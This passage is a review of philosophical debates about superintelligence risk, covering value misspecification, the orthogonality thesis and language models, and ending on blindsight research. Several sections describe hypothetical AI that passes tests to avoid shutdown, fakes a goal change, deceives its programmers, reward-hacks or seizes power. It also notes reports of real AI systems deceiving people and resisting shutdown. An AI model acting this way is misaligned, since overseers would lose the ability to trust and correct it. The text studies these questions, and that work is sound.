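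Yudkowsky returned to the exchange in *Magical Categories* (2008), and later tried to explain where Hibbard had gone wrong. In a 2011 passage that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky says that even good programmers tend to imagine an AI as a ghost in the machine that reads its code as instructions and ignores anything the programmer obviously didn't mean. The superintelligence in his story has no such ghost. It can see that a molecular face isn't a person, but it chooses its actions by the network's scores, and nothing in its design makes it correct them.

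### The Maverick Nanny

Loosemore's 2014 paper takes its title from a remark by the psychologist Gary Marcus, who wrote in The New Yorker that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put us all on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Luke Muehlhauser, then at MIRI, had imagined a superintelligence rewiring people so that they were happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore points out that we would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed such a plan, and he finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it has the same idea.

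He also suggests an obvious safeguard, extra code that compares the machine's plans with what its programmers say they want. Yudkowsky had considered this and called it "an extremely good idea", but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to check with its programmers before acting would operate on their brains before checking. The answer depends on whether the programmers tell it to do nothing without approval, which forbids unapproved brain surgery, or to get as much approval as possible, which may reward it.

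Loosemore thinks these stories seem plausible only because the people who tell them have one kind of machine in mind, which he calls "Canonical Logical AI". Each of its symbols stands for something in the world, and it combines them by fixed rules into statements that are true to some degree. Its goals are statements too, and it calculates a number for how good each possible state of the world would be.

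Loosemore's alternative is "swarm relaxation", in which a system consists of many small units that may mean nothing individually. Each unit keeps adjusting itself to fit a large number of weak constraints until the system settles down. People seem to do something like this when they read a word with a smudged letter, because the other letters and the rest of the sentence suggest what the letter must be. A swarm system would choose its actions in the same way. A plan to make people happy would have to fit everything the system knew about happiness, including the fact that people don't like being drugged against their will, so no single badly written line could determine what the system did. Loosemore adds that nobody has ever built a logical AI with general human-level intelligence, whereas the world's roughly seven billion people are all swarm systems.

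His argument centers on an assumption he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". A machine that follows it never doubts its conclusions, even when there is evidence that its reasoning went wrong. But a superintelligence would know that it makes mistakes. Some of its abstract concepts would be vague, some of its knowledge would be out of date, and its probabilities could be wrong. It would often have to stop searching before it had considered every possibility, and changes to its own reasoning system could have unexpected effects.

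The programmers could tell the nanny that its dopamine plan is the result of such an error. For the story to continue, the nanny would have to reply that it doesn't care. It would then know that it was fallible while behaving as if it were infallible, and Loosemore doubts that any coherent intelligence could tolerate that contradiction. He expects the machine to repair itself by changing its design to swarm relaxation and making the checking code as secure as possible. He therefore concludes that even the worst-designed logical AI would never become a Maverick Nanny.

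This argument works well against a machine with false beliefs. If the nanny wanted people to be happy and wrongly believed that a drip would achieve this, their screams should change its mind. But if its goal is simply to raise dopamine levels, it may not have made any mistake. It can agree with its programmers that they wrote the wrong goal, but this true belief about the past gives it no reason to change, just as the paperclip factory's machine had no reason to start caring about happiness.

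The prediction about self-repair has the same weakness. The nanny would use its current goal to judge any redesign, so it would reject one that ended the drips. It would have good reason to fix errors in its reasoning, but doing so might only make it better at drugging people.

Loosemore's preference for swarm systems looks better now than it did in 2014. Today's language models are neural networks, which are much more like his swarms than like his logical AI, and they are good at using context. But swarm systems are not necessarily kind, since his seven billion examples of them are humans, some of whom are murderers.

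### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He imagines asking a superintelligent genie to fulfil his values and ending up in a heap of ashes. A superintelligent genie would be smart enough to understand him and powerful enough to do what he wanted, and nobody had made this one hate him. The remaining possibility is that it understood him perfectly but had no interest in doing what he meant.

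In Bensinger's explanation, programmers first write a "seed", a fairly simple AI that can improve itself, and they have to give it a goal before it understands much about people. After it becomes superintelligent, it learns what they meant, perhaps better than they know themselves. But this understanding is part of its model of the world, while its goal still comes from the code they wrote at the beginning, which doesn't change when the AI learns that they regret it.

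The programmers would face the same problem if they told the seed to work out what friendliness is once it was clever enough, and then to adopt it as its goal, because they would have to turn that instruction into code too. They would have to give the seed a test for recognising friendliness, and if the test was slightly wrong, the seed would give itself the wrong goal. They could not get the right test from the superintelligence, which would not exist yet. Bensinger says that if they already knew how to make the seed care about what they meant, they would have solved the problem.

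This is a good answer to Hibbard, because it explains how a machine can tell two things apart and still have a goal that treats them alike. But it works only if programmers must specify the goal before the machine can understand ordinary language.

### Two meanings of "misunderstanding"

In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala (2015) realised after long discussions with Loosemore that people had missed Loosemore's point. His example is an AI whose programmer tests it on harder and harder tasks. She asks it to put a red block on a green one, turn off the lights and write a sonnet. She then asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and it replies that this wouldn't scan.

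To pass these tests, the AI has to use a lot of context to work out what the programmer wants. An AI that interpreted "make people happy" as an order to drug everyone would be ignoring so much context that it would have failed much earlier. For example, it might have written a sonnet when asked to move a block. Sotala agrees with Loosemore that many of the standard stories are unrealistic in this way.

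The two sides were using "misunderstanding" differently. Loosemore was describing a machine that tries to do what people mean and gets it wrong, while Bensinger was describing one whose programmers accidentally gave it a different goal from the one they intended. Bensinger's machine might interpret every instruction correctly and pass all the programmers' tests, perhaps because passing them keeps it switched on. Passing the tests is therefore good evidence that the machine understands people, but weaker evidence about what it would do if it no longer needed their approval.

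Sotala separates two further claims. His "Indifference Thesis" is that an AI can be dangerous without being hostile, because it may not care about some things people value. He compares this to the way people build houses over ants' nests. His "Difficulty Thesis" is that it is very hard to make an AI care about the right things, even for people who are trying. He thinks almost everyone would accept the first claim. He once held a strong version of the second but weakened it after learning that programs trained on simple language tasks pick up much of the complexity of human concepts as a side effect. He now claims only that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts.

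One of Sotala's reasons comes from someone he met who scored very high for psychopathy. Until quite a late age, this person thought people cried deliberately to get sympathy. They learned otherwise only when they asked a partner who was crying in their arms whether this was some kind of game. Even before that, they had been charming and socially successful. Their theory of other people was badly wrong, but it predicted behaviour well enough to get by. Sotala worries that an AI could likewise behave correctly while learning the wrong values. It would probably notice its mistake eventually, but by then it might use its better understanding only to deceive people.

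### What language models changed

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could give a sensible account of what people mean by happiness. It usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what its users intended, even when they worded their requests badly. Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should make Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger more optimistic.

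The standard reply was that nobody at MIRI had expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding people. Barnett agreed, but said he was making a different point. He thought MIRI's writers had expected programmers to face two separate problems. They would need a function that could judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and they would need to make the AI care about its judgments. Barnett claimed that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving the first problem, because it would answer anyone who asked which outcomes were good. Knowledge hidden inside a machine might be useless to its makers, since the machine could lie or stay silent.

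Barnett cites Soares's 2017 talk about Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia* as evidence of what MIRI used to think. Mickey tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett did not expect AI systems in the near future to fail at that sort of task.

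Barnett's point matters for the smiling faces because a good language model, used as the judge instead of the programmers' smile detector, would reject a galaxy full of molecular pictures. Bensinger's argument about the seed also looks weaker, because programmers no longer have to define friendliness before any machine can understand the word. Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky approved of a remark that controlling the earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence.

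Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was putting the right thing into its preferences. In a later comment, he explained that his story about the burning building was about how much information the preferences would need to contain. He used a figure of 13,333 bits, or the answers to that many yes-or-no questions, but said that anything between a hundred and a billion would be much the same problem. He meant the story to show only that these answers had to go into the preferences as well as the beliefs, not that they would be hard to put in.

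Yudkowsky's side also replied that a very short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody thinks this solves the problem. Barnett's defenders called the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the phone knows little about the decision and can't keep up with a superintelligence. They thought an AI built around a language model would be more like a person with a conscience, whose grasp of right and wrong is part of how they think.

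Participants also disagreed about which concepts an AI should care about. One on Yudkowsky's side wanted it to value things like having a low impact on the world and accepting correction, and said the training data lacked these concepts because they were not part of everyday human life. Another participant pointed out that people write about those ideas too. The first participant also thought the success of neural networks was bad news overall, because it is hard to tell what happens inside them.

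Barnett was right that an important obstacle had shrunk, even though MIRI had expected a superintelligence to understand people. But a language model's judgement is still a proxy. A superintelligence that tried to maximise GPT-4's rating might find a description, or even a string of nonsense, that GPT-4 rated above any good future. It would be exploiting GPT-4's mistakes just as the earlier machine exploited the smile detector's. GPT-4 itself searched for outcomes far less thoroughly, so its good behaviour was only limited evidence about how such a machine would behave.

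Someone who replied to Yudkowsky's comment on the burning building asked whether an AI would contradict his theory if it followed instructions as people intended and let them switch it off or change it. This hypothetical AI could also do many remote jobs, learn the video game Minecraft in a few hours and pursue a goal for months, all about as well as the top 1% of people. It would be a better test than GPT-4 because it would be more able to get its own way.

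### How human do a machine's motives need to be?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic. In his summary, they expect training to leave an AI with a mix of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour. The AI would most want a world that people considered worthless, and a superintelligence could create that world.

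Carlsmith isn't sure that the drives would be so strange. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in their training, so those concepts can shape their motives. By contrast, evolution could not make our ancestors aim at spreading their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. Carlsmith acknowledges that AI systems have deceived people and resisted being switched off, but he says they have mostly done so for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task. He still finds it quite plausible that their motives will be alien.

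He mainly argues that alien motives need not be fatal. He accepts that if a very powerful machine shaped the whole future according to slightly wrong values, the result would probably be worthless to us, so he doesn't want anyone to build such a machine with current methods. He would prefer AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks these could be safe without having exactly the right values.

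The difference is that a refusal can apply to an action rather than to its long-term results. Someone with a firm rule against lying would refuse to lie today even if that meant telling five lies next week. Similarly, Carlsmith's AI would reject any action that didn't follow its instructions. It would not be adding up scores over a billion faces, so a small error in its concepts would be less likely to grow into a catastrophe. He compares it to a program that recognises cats, which may make odd mistakes that no person would make, especially with pictures designed to fool it, and still be reliable enough to use.

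That comparison has limits, because an AI's search for a good plan may turn up the cases its rules handle badly. Carlsmith admits that people will want some AI systems to pursue long-term results, such as making a lot of money without breaking the law. The harder a system tries to make money, the more likely it is to find something harmful that its idea of law-breaking doesn't cover. If its concepts are alien, people will also find it harder to predict what that will be. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have so many ways of taking over that even one open-ended desire could be enough to make it try. Carlsmith thinks its other motives could outweigh that desire, especially if people limit its opportunities. But he also calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives to refuse power.

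### The paperclip stories that remain

In the popular version of the paperclip story, the owner of a stationery company tells an AI to make as many paperclips as it can, and it takes her literally and destroys the world. Hibbard and Loosemore think a superintelligence could not misunderstand her so badly, and Barnett adds that language models don't usually take instructions so literally. Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on this version, since he expects a superintelligence to know exactly what she meant.

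He and Soares defend a version in which the AI makes a sensible number of paperclips for as long as it needs her approval. Once it is powerful enough to do without her, it pursues whatever desires its training gave it, which might have nothing to do with paperclips. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen but thinks it might be possible to build an AI that has some strange desires and still refuses to take over.

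## Whether intelligence can be separated from values

A machine with a pointless goal is a threat only if it keeps that goal as it becomes more intelligent. Müller and Cannon doubt that it would, because a machine intelligent enough to overpower humanity should also be able to question whether a goal such as making paperclips matters. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the machine could not become that intelligent, because without a rich set of values it would never work out what to pay attention to.

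### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the usual case for danger as an argument with two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

Müller and Cannon examine an argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Its premises are that humans would lose control of a superintelligence and that an intelligent system could have any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. People expect to lose control because they imagine a general intelligence, like a human mind but better at everything, which could question its goals. The second premise is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which never questions its goals.

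Perhaps instrumental intelligence alone could be dangerous. To test this, Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of AlphaGo whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. People who fear such a machine expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They do not expect it to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

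Müller and Cannon find this line arbitrary. A real Go program has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to widen its "frame", the range of things it treats as relevant, to include power stations, banks and its opponent's physical weaknesses. They see no reason why the frame should widen that far and still exclude the question of whether Go matters.

They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, whereas the general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may see that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

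These examples don't show that intelligence leads an agent to question its ultimate goals. The general gives up the battle to help win the war, but she has not asked whether her side deserves to win. The adult probably never cared much about beating a four-year-old. A paperclip maximiser could be just as flexible, closing a factory this year to build a better one next year, without questioning whether it should make paperclips.

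### Why reflection might leave a goal unchanged

Müller and Cannon list four ways in which a superintelligence might hold on to a bad goal:

- It is unable to reflect on its goals.
- It is able to reflect on them but would not do so.
- It would reflect on them but never revise them.
- It would revise them but still not act on the new ones.

Müller and Cannon consider all four implausible, because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, examines each of the four in turn.

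He agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals, since by definition it greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains, including ethics. He also agrees that it would act on any new goal it adopted, because AI researchers use "goal" to mean whatever a machine acts to achieve. He isn't sure how often it would reflect. People seem to question their lives more than other animals do, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do so even more, but he considers this a wild extrapolation and thinks the answer may depend on the machine's design.

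The remaining possibility is that the machine would reflect on its goal without revising it, which Häggström thinks would normally happen. It would judge any new goal by the number of paperclips that goal led to, as the factory machine did when it could have switched to making people happier.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow view. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal must never have been to maximise paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal.

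Häggström has a similar answer to the complaint about AlphaGo+++. The machine could consider whether killing everyone would be bad, he argues, but it would not conclude that it was. To this machine, "bad" means only "likely to reduce the number of games I win", and in that sense the claim is false. Greater intelligence makes people and machines less likely to accept false claims. Häggström suggests that people try out different goals partly because they are confused about what they want. He thinks the nearest human equivalent of the machine's dedication is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

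This reasoning assumes that there is no better standard for the machine to discover. Müller and Cannon say that defenders of the orthogonality thesis could declare all goals equally good, but would then have to argue for this, and could call human extinction bad only by their own standards. Häggström calls this a straw man. He doubts that there are objective moral truths, yet he still argues about ethics almost every day. But he accepts that his defence of the thesis would be in trouble if such truths existed and could motivate a machine.

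### Threats and bargains

Even without moral truths, a paperclip maximiser could change its goal for the sake of paperclips, as the factory machine would to win a large order. Häggström imagines that an even more powerful AI, which cares only about ecosystems, captures the machine and reads its code. The captor orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The machine compares the two outcomes and rewrites its goal. (Häggström notes that it might refuse if it followed a theory of rational choice partly designed to discourage blackmail.)

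Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use cases like this to separate two versions of the thesis. Weak orthogonality means that more or less any combination of intelligence and final goal is possible in some environment, while strong orthogonality means that it is possible in every environment. The ultimatum is a counterexample to strong orthogonality because a superintelligence can't remain a paperclip maximiser under the captor's control. It doesn't refute weak orthogonality, because the machine could have kept its goal if it had never met the captor.

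How far an AI's goal shifts depends on how much it has to fear from others. Miller and colleagues think an AI that is by far the most powerful agent has no reason to change its goal. If it has a few powerful neighbours, it may give their wishes some weight so they will trust it. If it competes with many equals, and a slight disadvantage means death, it may have to give up nearly everything it originally cared about to become a more attractive ally or less worth threatening.

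This could help people while an AI is still weak. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser of human-level intelligence that realises its programmers will probably switch it off. They would not believe a promise to respect their wishes, so it actually changes its goal, giving their wishes as much weight as paperclips. It later extends its concern to humanity as a whole, and by the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

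The story works only if the programmers can read the machine's goals well enough to recognise a real change. Otherwise the machine would do better, by its original standard, to fake one. Bargaining can also lead a machine away from human values. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser allies with a thumbtack maximiser, and each adopts half of the other's goal. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens them with war. They give in because the three could make so many thumbtacks together. The former paperclip maximiser ends up wanting to rid the universe of paperclips, having behaved rationally at every step without learning anything about what is worth wanting.

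### If there are moral truths

Häggström concedes that most of his reply would fail if there were objective moral truths (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them would compel the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If all three conditions were met, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would give up paperclips unless morality favoured making them. He admits that his answer to Lindenfors would then be circular, because it assumed that a machine could have a stable goal of maximising paperclips.

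*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that people and AI systems will agree about them. On this view, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. But the comparison with mathematics explains only how an AI might discover moral truths, not why it would act on them, since proving a theorem doesn't oblige anyone to do anything.

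Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Pearce's claim that people who aren't disturbed by torture haven't understood it is closely related. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Dung argues that even a strong version of internalism would not make a superintelligence safe.

Dung's argument relies on amoralists, such as a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives wise advice but feels no inclination to follow any of it. An internalist can accept that such a person could exist but say that he isn't making sincere moral judgements, and that by "ought" he only means something like "what other people call right". She can say the same of a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, though, as Dung says, this is not comforting.

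He is right about internalism as philosophers usually understand it, as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. The Tall Order depends on a causal claim, that becoming intelligent enough will produce moral motives. That might be true, but it doesn't follow from the definition of a moral judgement.

The underlying views are fairly popular. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. He thinks realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism, so fewer people probably hold both than these figures suggest.

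The Tall Order would not necessarily save humanity either. Häggström cites a passage in which Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires us to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn matter, including human brains, into "hedonium", which is much like Pearce's utilitronium. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests setting aside the Milky Way for people and animals and converting almost everything else. But if the Tall Order held, we could not insist on this compromise, because the machine would do what morality required.

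### Petersen's argument from coherence

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Petersen (2016) offers another route to an ethical superintelligence, starting from the difficulty of defining a paperclip. Do staples count? Does a paperclip count if it is only 20 nanometres long, exists only in a computer simulation, or could never hold paper because the machine has already turned the paper and the people into paperclips? Programmers could not settle every question like this in advance, so the machine would have to learn some of its final goal.

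It is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal. A machine built to make paperclips can learn that mining is useful by checking whether it leads to more paperclips. But if it checks the paperclip goal against a deeper standard, that standard was its final goal all along, and if it has no deeper standard, any change to the goal looks arbitrary. Petersen's solution is for the machine to adjust its beliefs and goals until they cohere, without treating any of them as untouchable. People do something similar when they start with a vague wish to be happy and gradually work out what that would involve.

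Petersen argues that an agent must also be coherent over time. He borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street about Hortense, who, like the man Parfit imagined, is indifferent to what happens to her on future Tuesdays. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems more like two people in conflict than one person with odd tastes. A coherent agent would treat its later selves as partners in a single project.

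For software, the partners could include copies and redesigned descendants, because there may be no fact about which of them is the original machine. Petersen then extends the project back to the machine's designers, who started it, so their goals help to determine what the machine's own goal is. They wanted paperclips that people could use, which requires people. Other people's goals shaped theirs, and the machine would end up looking for a goal that fitted everyone's as well as possible. Petersen thinks this is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

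The backward step, from successors to predecessors, is the hardest to accept. A paperclip maximiser has a good reason to make its successors share its goal, because they will then make paperclips. It has no such reason to adopt the goals of the people who came before it. A man can understand perfectly why his father trained him to run the family shop and still sell it. Petersen mentions an objection to an older argument of this kind, that the Roman emperor Caligula could have had a fully coherent plan to maximise suffering. Coming to believe that there are no sharp boundaries between people would not necessarily make Caligula kinder.

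Petersen also allows that a superintelligence might have nothing to learn about its goal. Engineers might specify a paperclip precisely, by its alloy, shape and size, and that might be enough of a goal. In that case, he says, we would still be in serious trouble. Overall, he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

### Heylighen and the frame problem

Heylighen begins with living things. Unlike a ball, which rolls wherever someone pushes it, a thirsty animal looks for water. Organisms must keep maintaining and rebuilding themselves or they die, and natural selection has equipped them to distinguish what helps from what harms. Bitterness, for example, is a rough sign of poison, so an animal spits out a bitter berry before it does harm. In humans, such signals work alongside feelings, beliefs and social norms. These influences often conflict, and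 Heylighen thinks nothing combines them into a single score.

He concludes that an AI system has no drive of its own to survive or dominate, because it does not have to keep itself alive, and that it gets its goals from its users. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects machines to be ambitious because people are. But it doesn't answer the worry about the paperclip maximiser, which also gets its goal from people and would protect itself only to make more paperclips.

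He also concludes that values determine what an animal notices, so that it reacts to the crack of a twig and ignores most of the forest. An agent without values would face the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts and consequences are relevant to an action.

Heylighen assumes that a chess game lasts 60 turns, with about 30 possible moves at each turn, which makes 30⁶⁰ possible sequences. A computer that chose its move by checking every sequence, at a billion a second, would need about 10⁷² years.

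| Turns ahead | Sequences to check | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 729 million | Less than a second |
| 10 | 590 trillion | About a week |
| 12 | 530,000 trillion | About 17 years |
| 60 | 4 × 10⁸⁸ | About 10⁷² years |

A computer a thousand times faster could look only about two turns further ahead. Good players manage because they know from experience which few moves are worth considering.

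Heylighen questions how an AI could list everything that might get in the way of making paperclips, since the real world, unlike chess, has no complete list of legal moves. The AI would have to consider hurricanes, blackouts, nesting birds, software bugs and every human being, and then every way of dealing with each of them. The solutions would also interfere with one another. Replacing wooden parts with metal would stop termites but encourage rust, and replacing the metal with concrete would bring concrete rot. He concludes that no realistic utility function is physically computable, and that an AI that single-mindedly tries to maximise one is astronomically unlikely ever to be able to exterminate humanity.

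Heylighen argues that language models escape the frame problem because they learn from people what is relevant. If an answer is 500 words long and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. A model avoids comparing them all by repeatedly picking a plausible next word. What counts as plausible depends on the texts it learned from, whose authors had values, so the model absorbs human values along with human knowledge. If asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it might propose new materials, but Heylighen puts the probability that it would propose human flesh at zero.

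### Relevance without human values

Heylighen makes a good case that an intelligent agent needs some way of telling what matters, but this is not the same as needing human values. One of his examples is the bat, which uses echoes to tell insects from obstacles. It picks out what is relevant very well without any concern for the insects.

Learned rules of thumb can also guide a machine's attention. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It learned which moves were worth examining, and it learned to value only positions likely to lead to a win. A paperclip maximiser could similarly learn that news about steel prices usually affects its output and that news about tennis usually doesn't.

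Board games are unusually easy to learn through self-play, because a program can play millions of games and every game has a clear result. A machine can't practise taking over the world millions of times, so it might have to learn about human affairs from what people have written, and perhaps it would absorb some of their values. This is the best part of Heylighen's argument, and it applies directly to today's language models. But a machine can take account of what people care about without caring about it too, just as a burglar finds out when a family will be on holiday so that he can rob their house.

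Later training can also change what a model does with its knowledge. Dung points out that developers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for some results and not others, to make systems very good at obtaining almost any reward. Some programs that play video games have learned to move in circles forever because this scores higher than playing properly. Commercial language models also go through reinforcement learning after learning from human text. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of real-world skills from just any reward, and if it couldn't, Heylighen would be partly right.

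Heylighen's probability of zero is hard to defend. People write about murderers and tyrants as well as responsible factory managers, and a language model learns from all of it. He makes an exception for discussions of Bostrom's paperclip story, which may also be in a model's training data.

A machine could still do harm without optimising perfectly. The best chess programs examine almost none of those 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, yet they beat every human player. The sailors who landed on Mauritius in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries had no master list of obstacles and no plan to exterminate the dodo, but their hunting and the animals they brought wiped it out. People can't consider every possibility either, so a machine would only have to plan better than they do to defeat them.

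Heylighen's argument does count against a machine that tries to work everything out from scratch, guided by a single number. Yudkowsky's description of the simple paperclip machine leaves out most of what makes it intelligent, which is how it finds a few good plans among an astronomical number of bad ones.

Heylighen also accepts that AI could become dangerous if people let it copy itself. Systems that spread better would become more common, and they might evolve values of their own and compete with people for electricity. So he doesn't think intelligence has to come with values that suit us.

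### What is possible and what is likely

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong acknowledges that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. Like Bostrom, he makes an exception for agents that want to be less intelligent, and he adds that no agent could function if it needed five planets' worth of material just to write down its goal. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any other goal. To deny this, someone would have to name a goal and claim that a society of people could never build an efficient machine to pursue it, even if they were highly motivated and had a million years and huge resources. That claim is hard to believe when the goal is making paperclips.

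In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky uses "strong" for a different claim from the one Miller and colleagues discuss. His strong form is that an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder to create than the goal is to achieve. He imagines an alien who pays us a million dollars for every paperclip we make, and says that we would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make many. The example shows that general intelligence can serve a trivial goal. It doesn't quite show that a mind could have that goal for its own sake, because we would be making paperclips for the money.

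None of this shows how likely such a machine is. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* objects that people often go from claiming that a superintelligence could have hostile or pointless goals to claiming that it probably will. Some also assume that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated, as if a superintelligence's goal were drawn at random from all possible goals. The essay suggests that the two might be related in practice, because most developers want their AI to have goals that people can live with, copying human minds may turn out to be the easiest way to build intelligent ones, and a machine may be unable to model social life well without acquiring some social feeling.

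The arguments against orthogonality therefore threaten different claims.

| Claim | What would undermine it |
|---|---|
| In some environment, a superintelligence could have a trivial final goal (weak orthogonality) | Müller and Cannon's argument, if reflection itself changes goals, or the Moral Realism Tall Order |
| It could have that goal in any environment (strong orthogonality) | Häggström's ultimatum and the bargains that Miller and colleagues describe |
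| A trivial goal adds no difficulty of its own (Yudkowsky's strong form) | Heylighen's argument, if judging relevance depends on human values |
| The superintelligences people build will probably have pointless goals | Petersen's argument and Heylighen's account of language models |

The ultimatum is the only clear success in the table, but it matters least to Bostrom's story because the machine in that story has no equals. Müller and Cannon show that a superintelligence could question its goal, but they would need something like the Tall Order to show that it would then abandon that goal.

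The evidence about likelihood is more mixed. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to study how robots ought to behave, argues that AI systems naturally acquire common sense as they become more general, and that this makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. Thorstad cites work suggesting that language models are much less prone to exploit badly worded goals because they have a good understanding of morality. These are reasons to expect fewer crude mistakes, but like passing the tests in Sotala's example, they are better evidence of what a system understands than of what motivates it.

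People provide some evidence too. In a summary of his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But Armstrong's list of brilliant people with bad morals includes Philipp Lenard, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who supported them. Even if intelligence tends to make people morally better, people all start with human feelings and a human upbringing, so the pattern might not extend to machines.

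AI could be dangerous even if intelligence and goals are related to some degree. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses the orthogonality thesis only to show that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power. Armstrong similarly concludes that designers cannot rely on intelligence to produce good goals and will have to put them in deliberately.

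## What experience does for a mind

A machine with a dangerous goal would still need the ability to pursue it. Pearce thinks a machine that felt nothing would lack part of that ability, but Yudkowsky and Soares see no strong reason to think so. Nobody has tested either view directly. The closest evidence comes from people who respond to things they say they cannot see.

### Blindsight

In 1974, the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues described D.B., a man whose surgeons had removed much of the primary visual cortex on one side of his brain. He said he saw nothing in most of the left half of his visual field, but when they made him guess, he could point to a light there and tell an X from an O, which astonished him. Another patient, T.N., had lost the primary visual cortex on both sides to two strokes. In 2008, Beatrice de Gelder's team asked him to walk down a cluttered corridor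 without his stick, and he steered around the obstacles without being aware of seeing them.

It is hard to know whether such patients really see nothing. Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey tested this in 2007 by having a patient called G.Y. bet on his guesses. G.Y. was right about 70% of the time, so he would have won the most by always placing the larger bet. But he placed it on only about half of his correct guesses, which suggests that he often didn't know they were correct.

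The philosopher Ian Phillips thinks that blindsight is just very poor conscious vision. If you had only the faintest impression of a shape, you may well say you saw nothing, but you will use that impression when made to choose between an X and an O. Caution could also explain G.Y.'s small bets. Some patients do report something, and D.B. sometimes had a feeling that a shape was smooth or jagged. When Morten Overgaard's team let a patient rate the clarity of each image on a four-point scale, instead of saying "seen" or "not seen", the patient's accuracy rose with the ratings.

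If Phillips is right, blindsight isn't an example of ability without experience. Even if he is wrong, the ability is modest, because patients detect less in the blind field than other people do and rarely act on what they detect unless prompted. These limits may have nothing to do with missing experience, though, since the patients have also lost a large piece of visual cortex, which might be enough to explain them.

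### How much people can do unconsciously

People with undamaged brains also respond to things they don't notice. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an experiment in which an arrow appears for 14 milliseconds before a second arrow hides it. People have to say which way the second arrow points. They answer faster if the first one pointed the same way, even when they couldn't see it.

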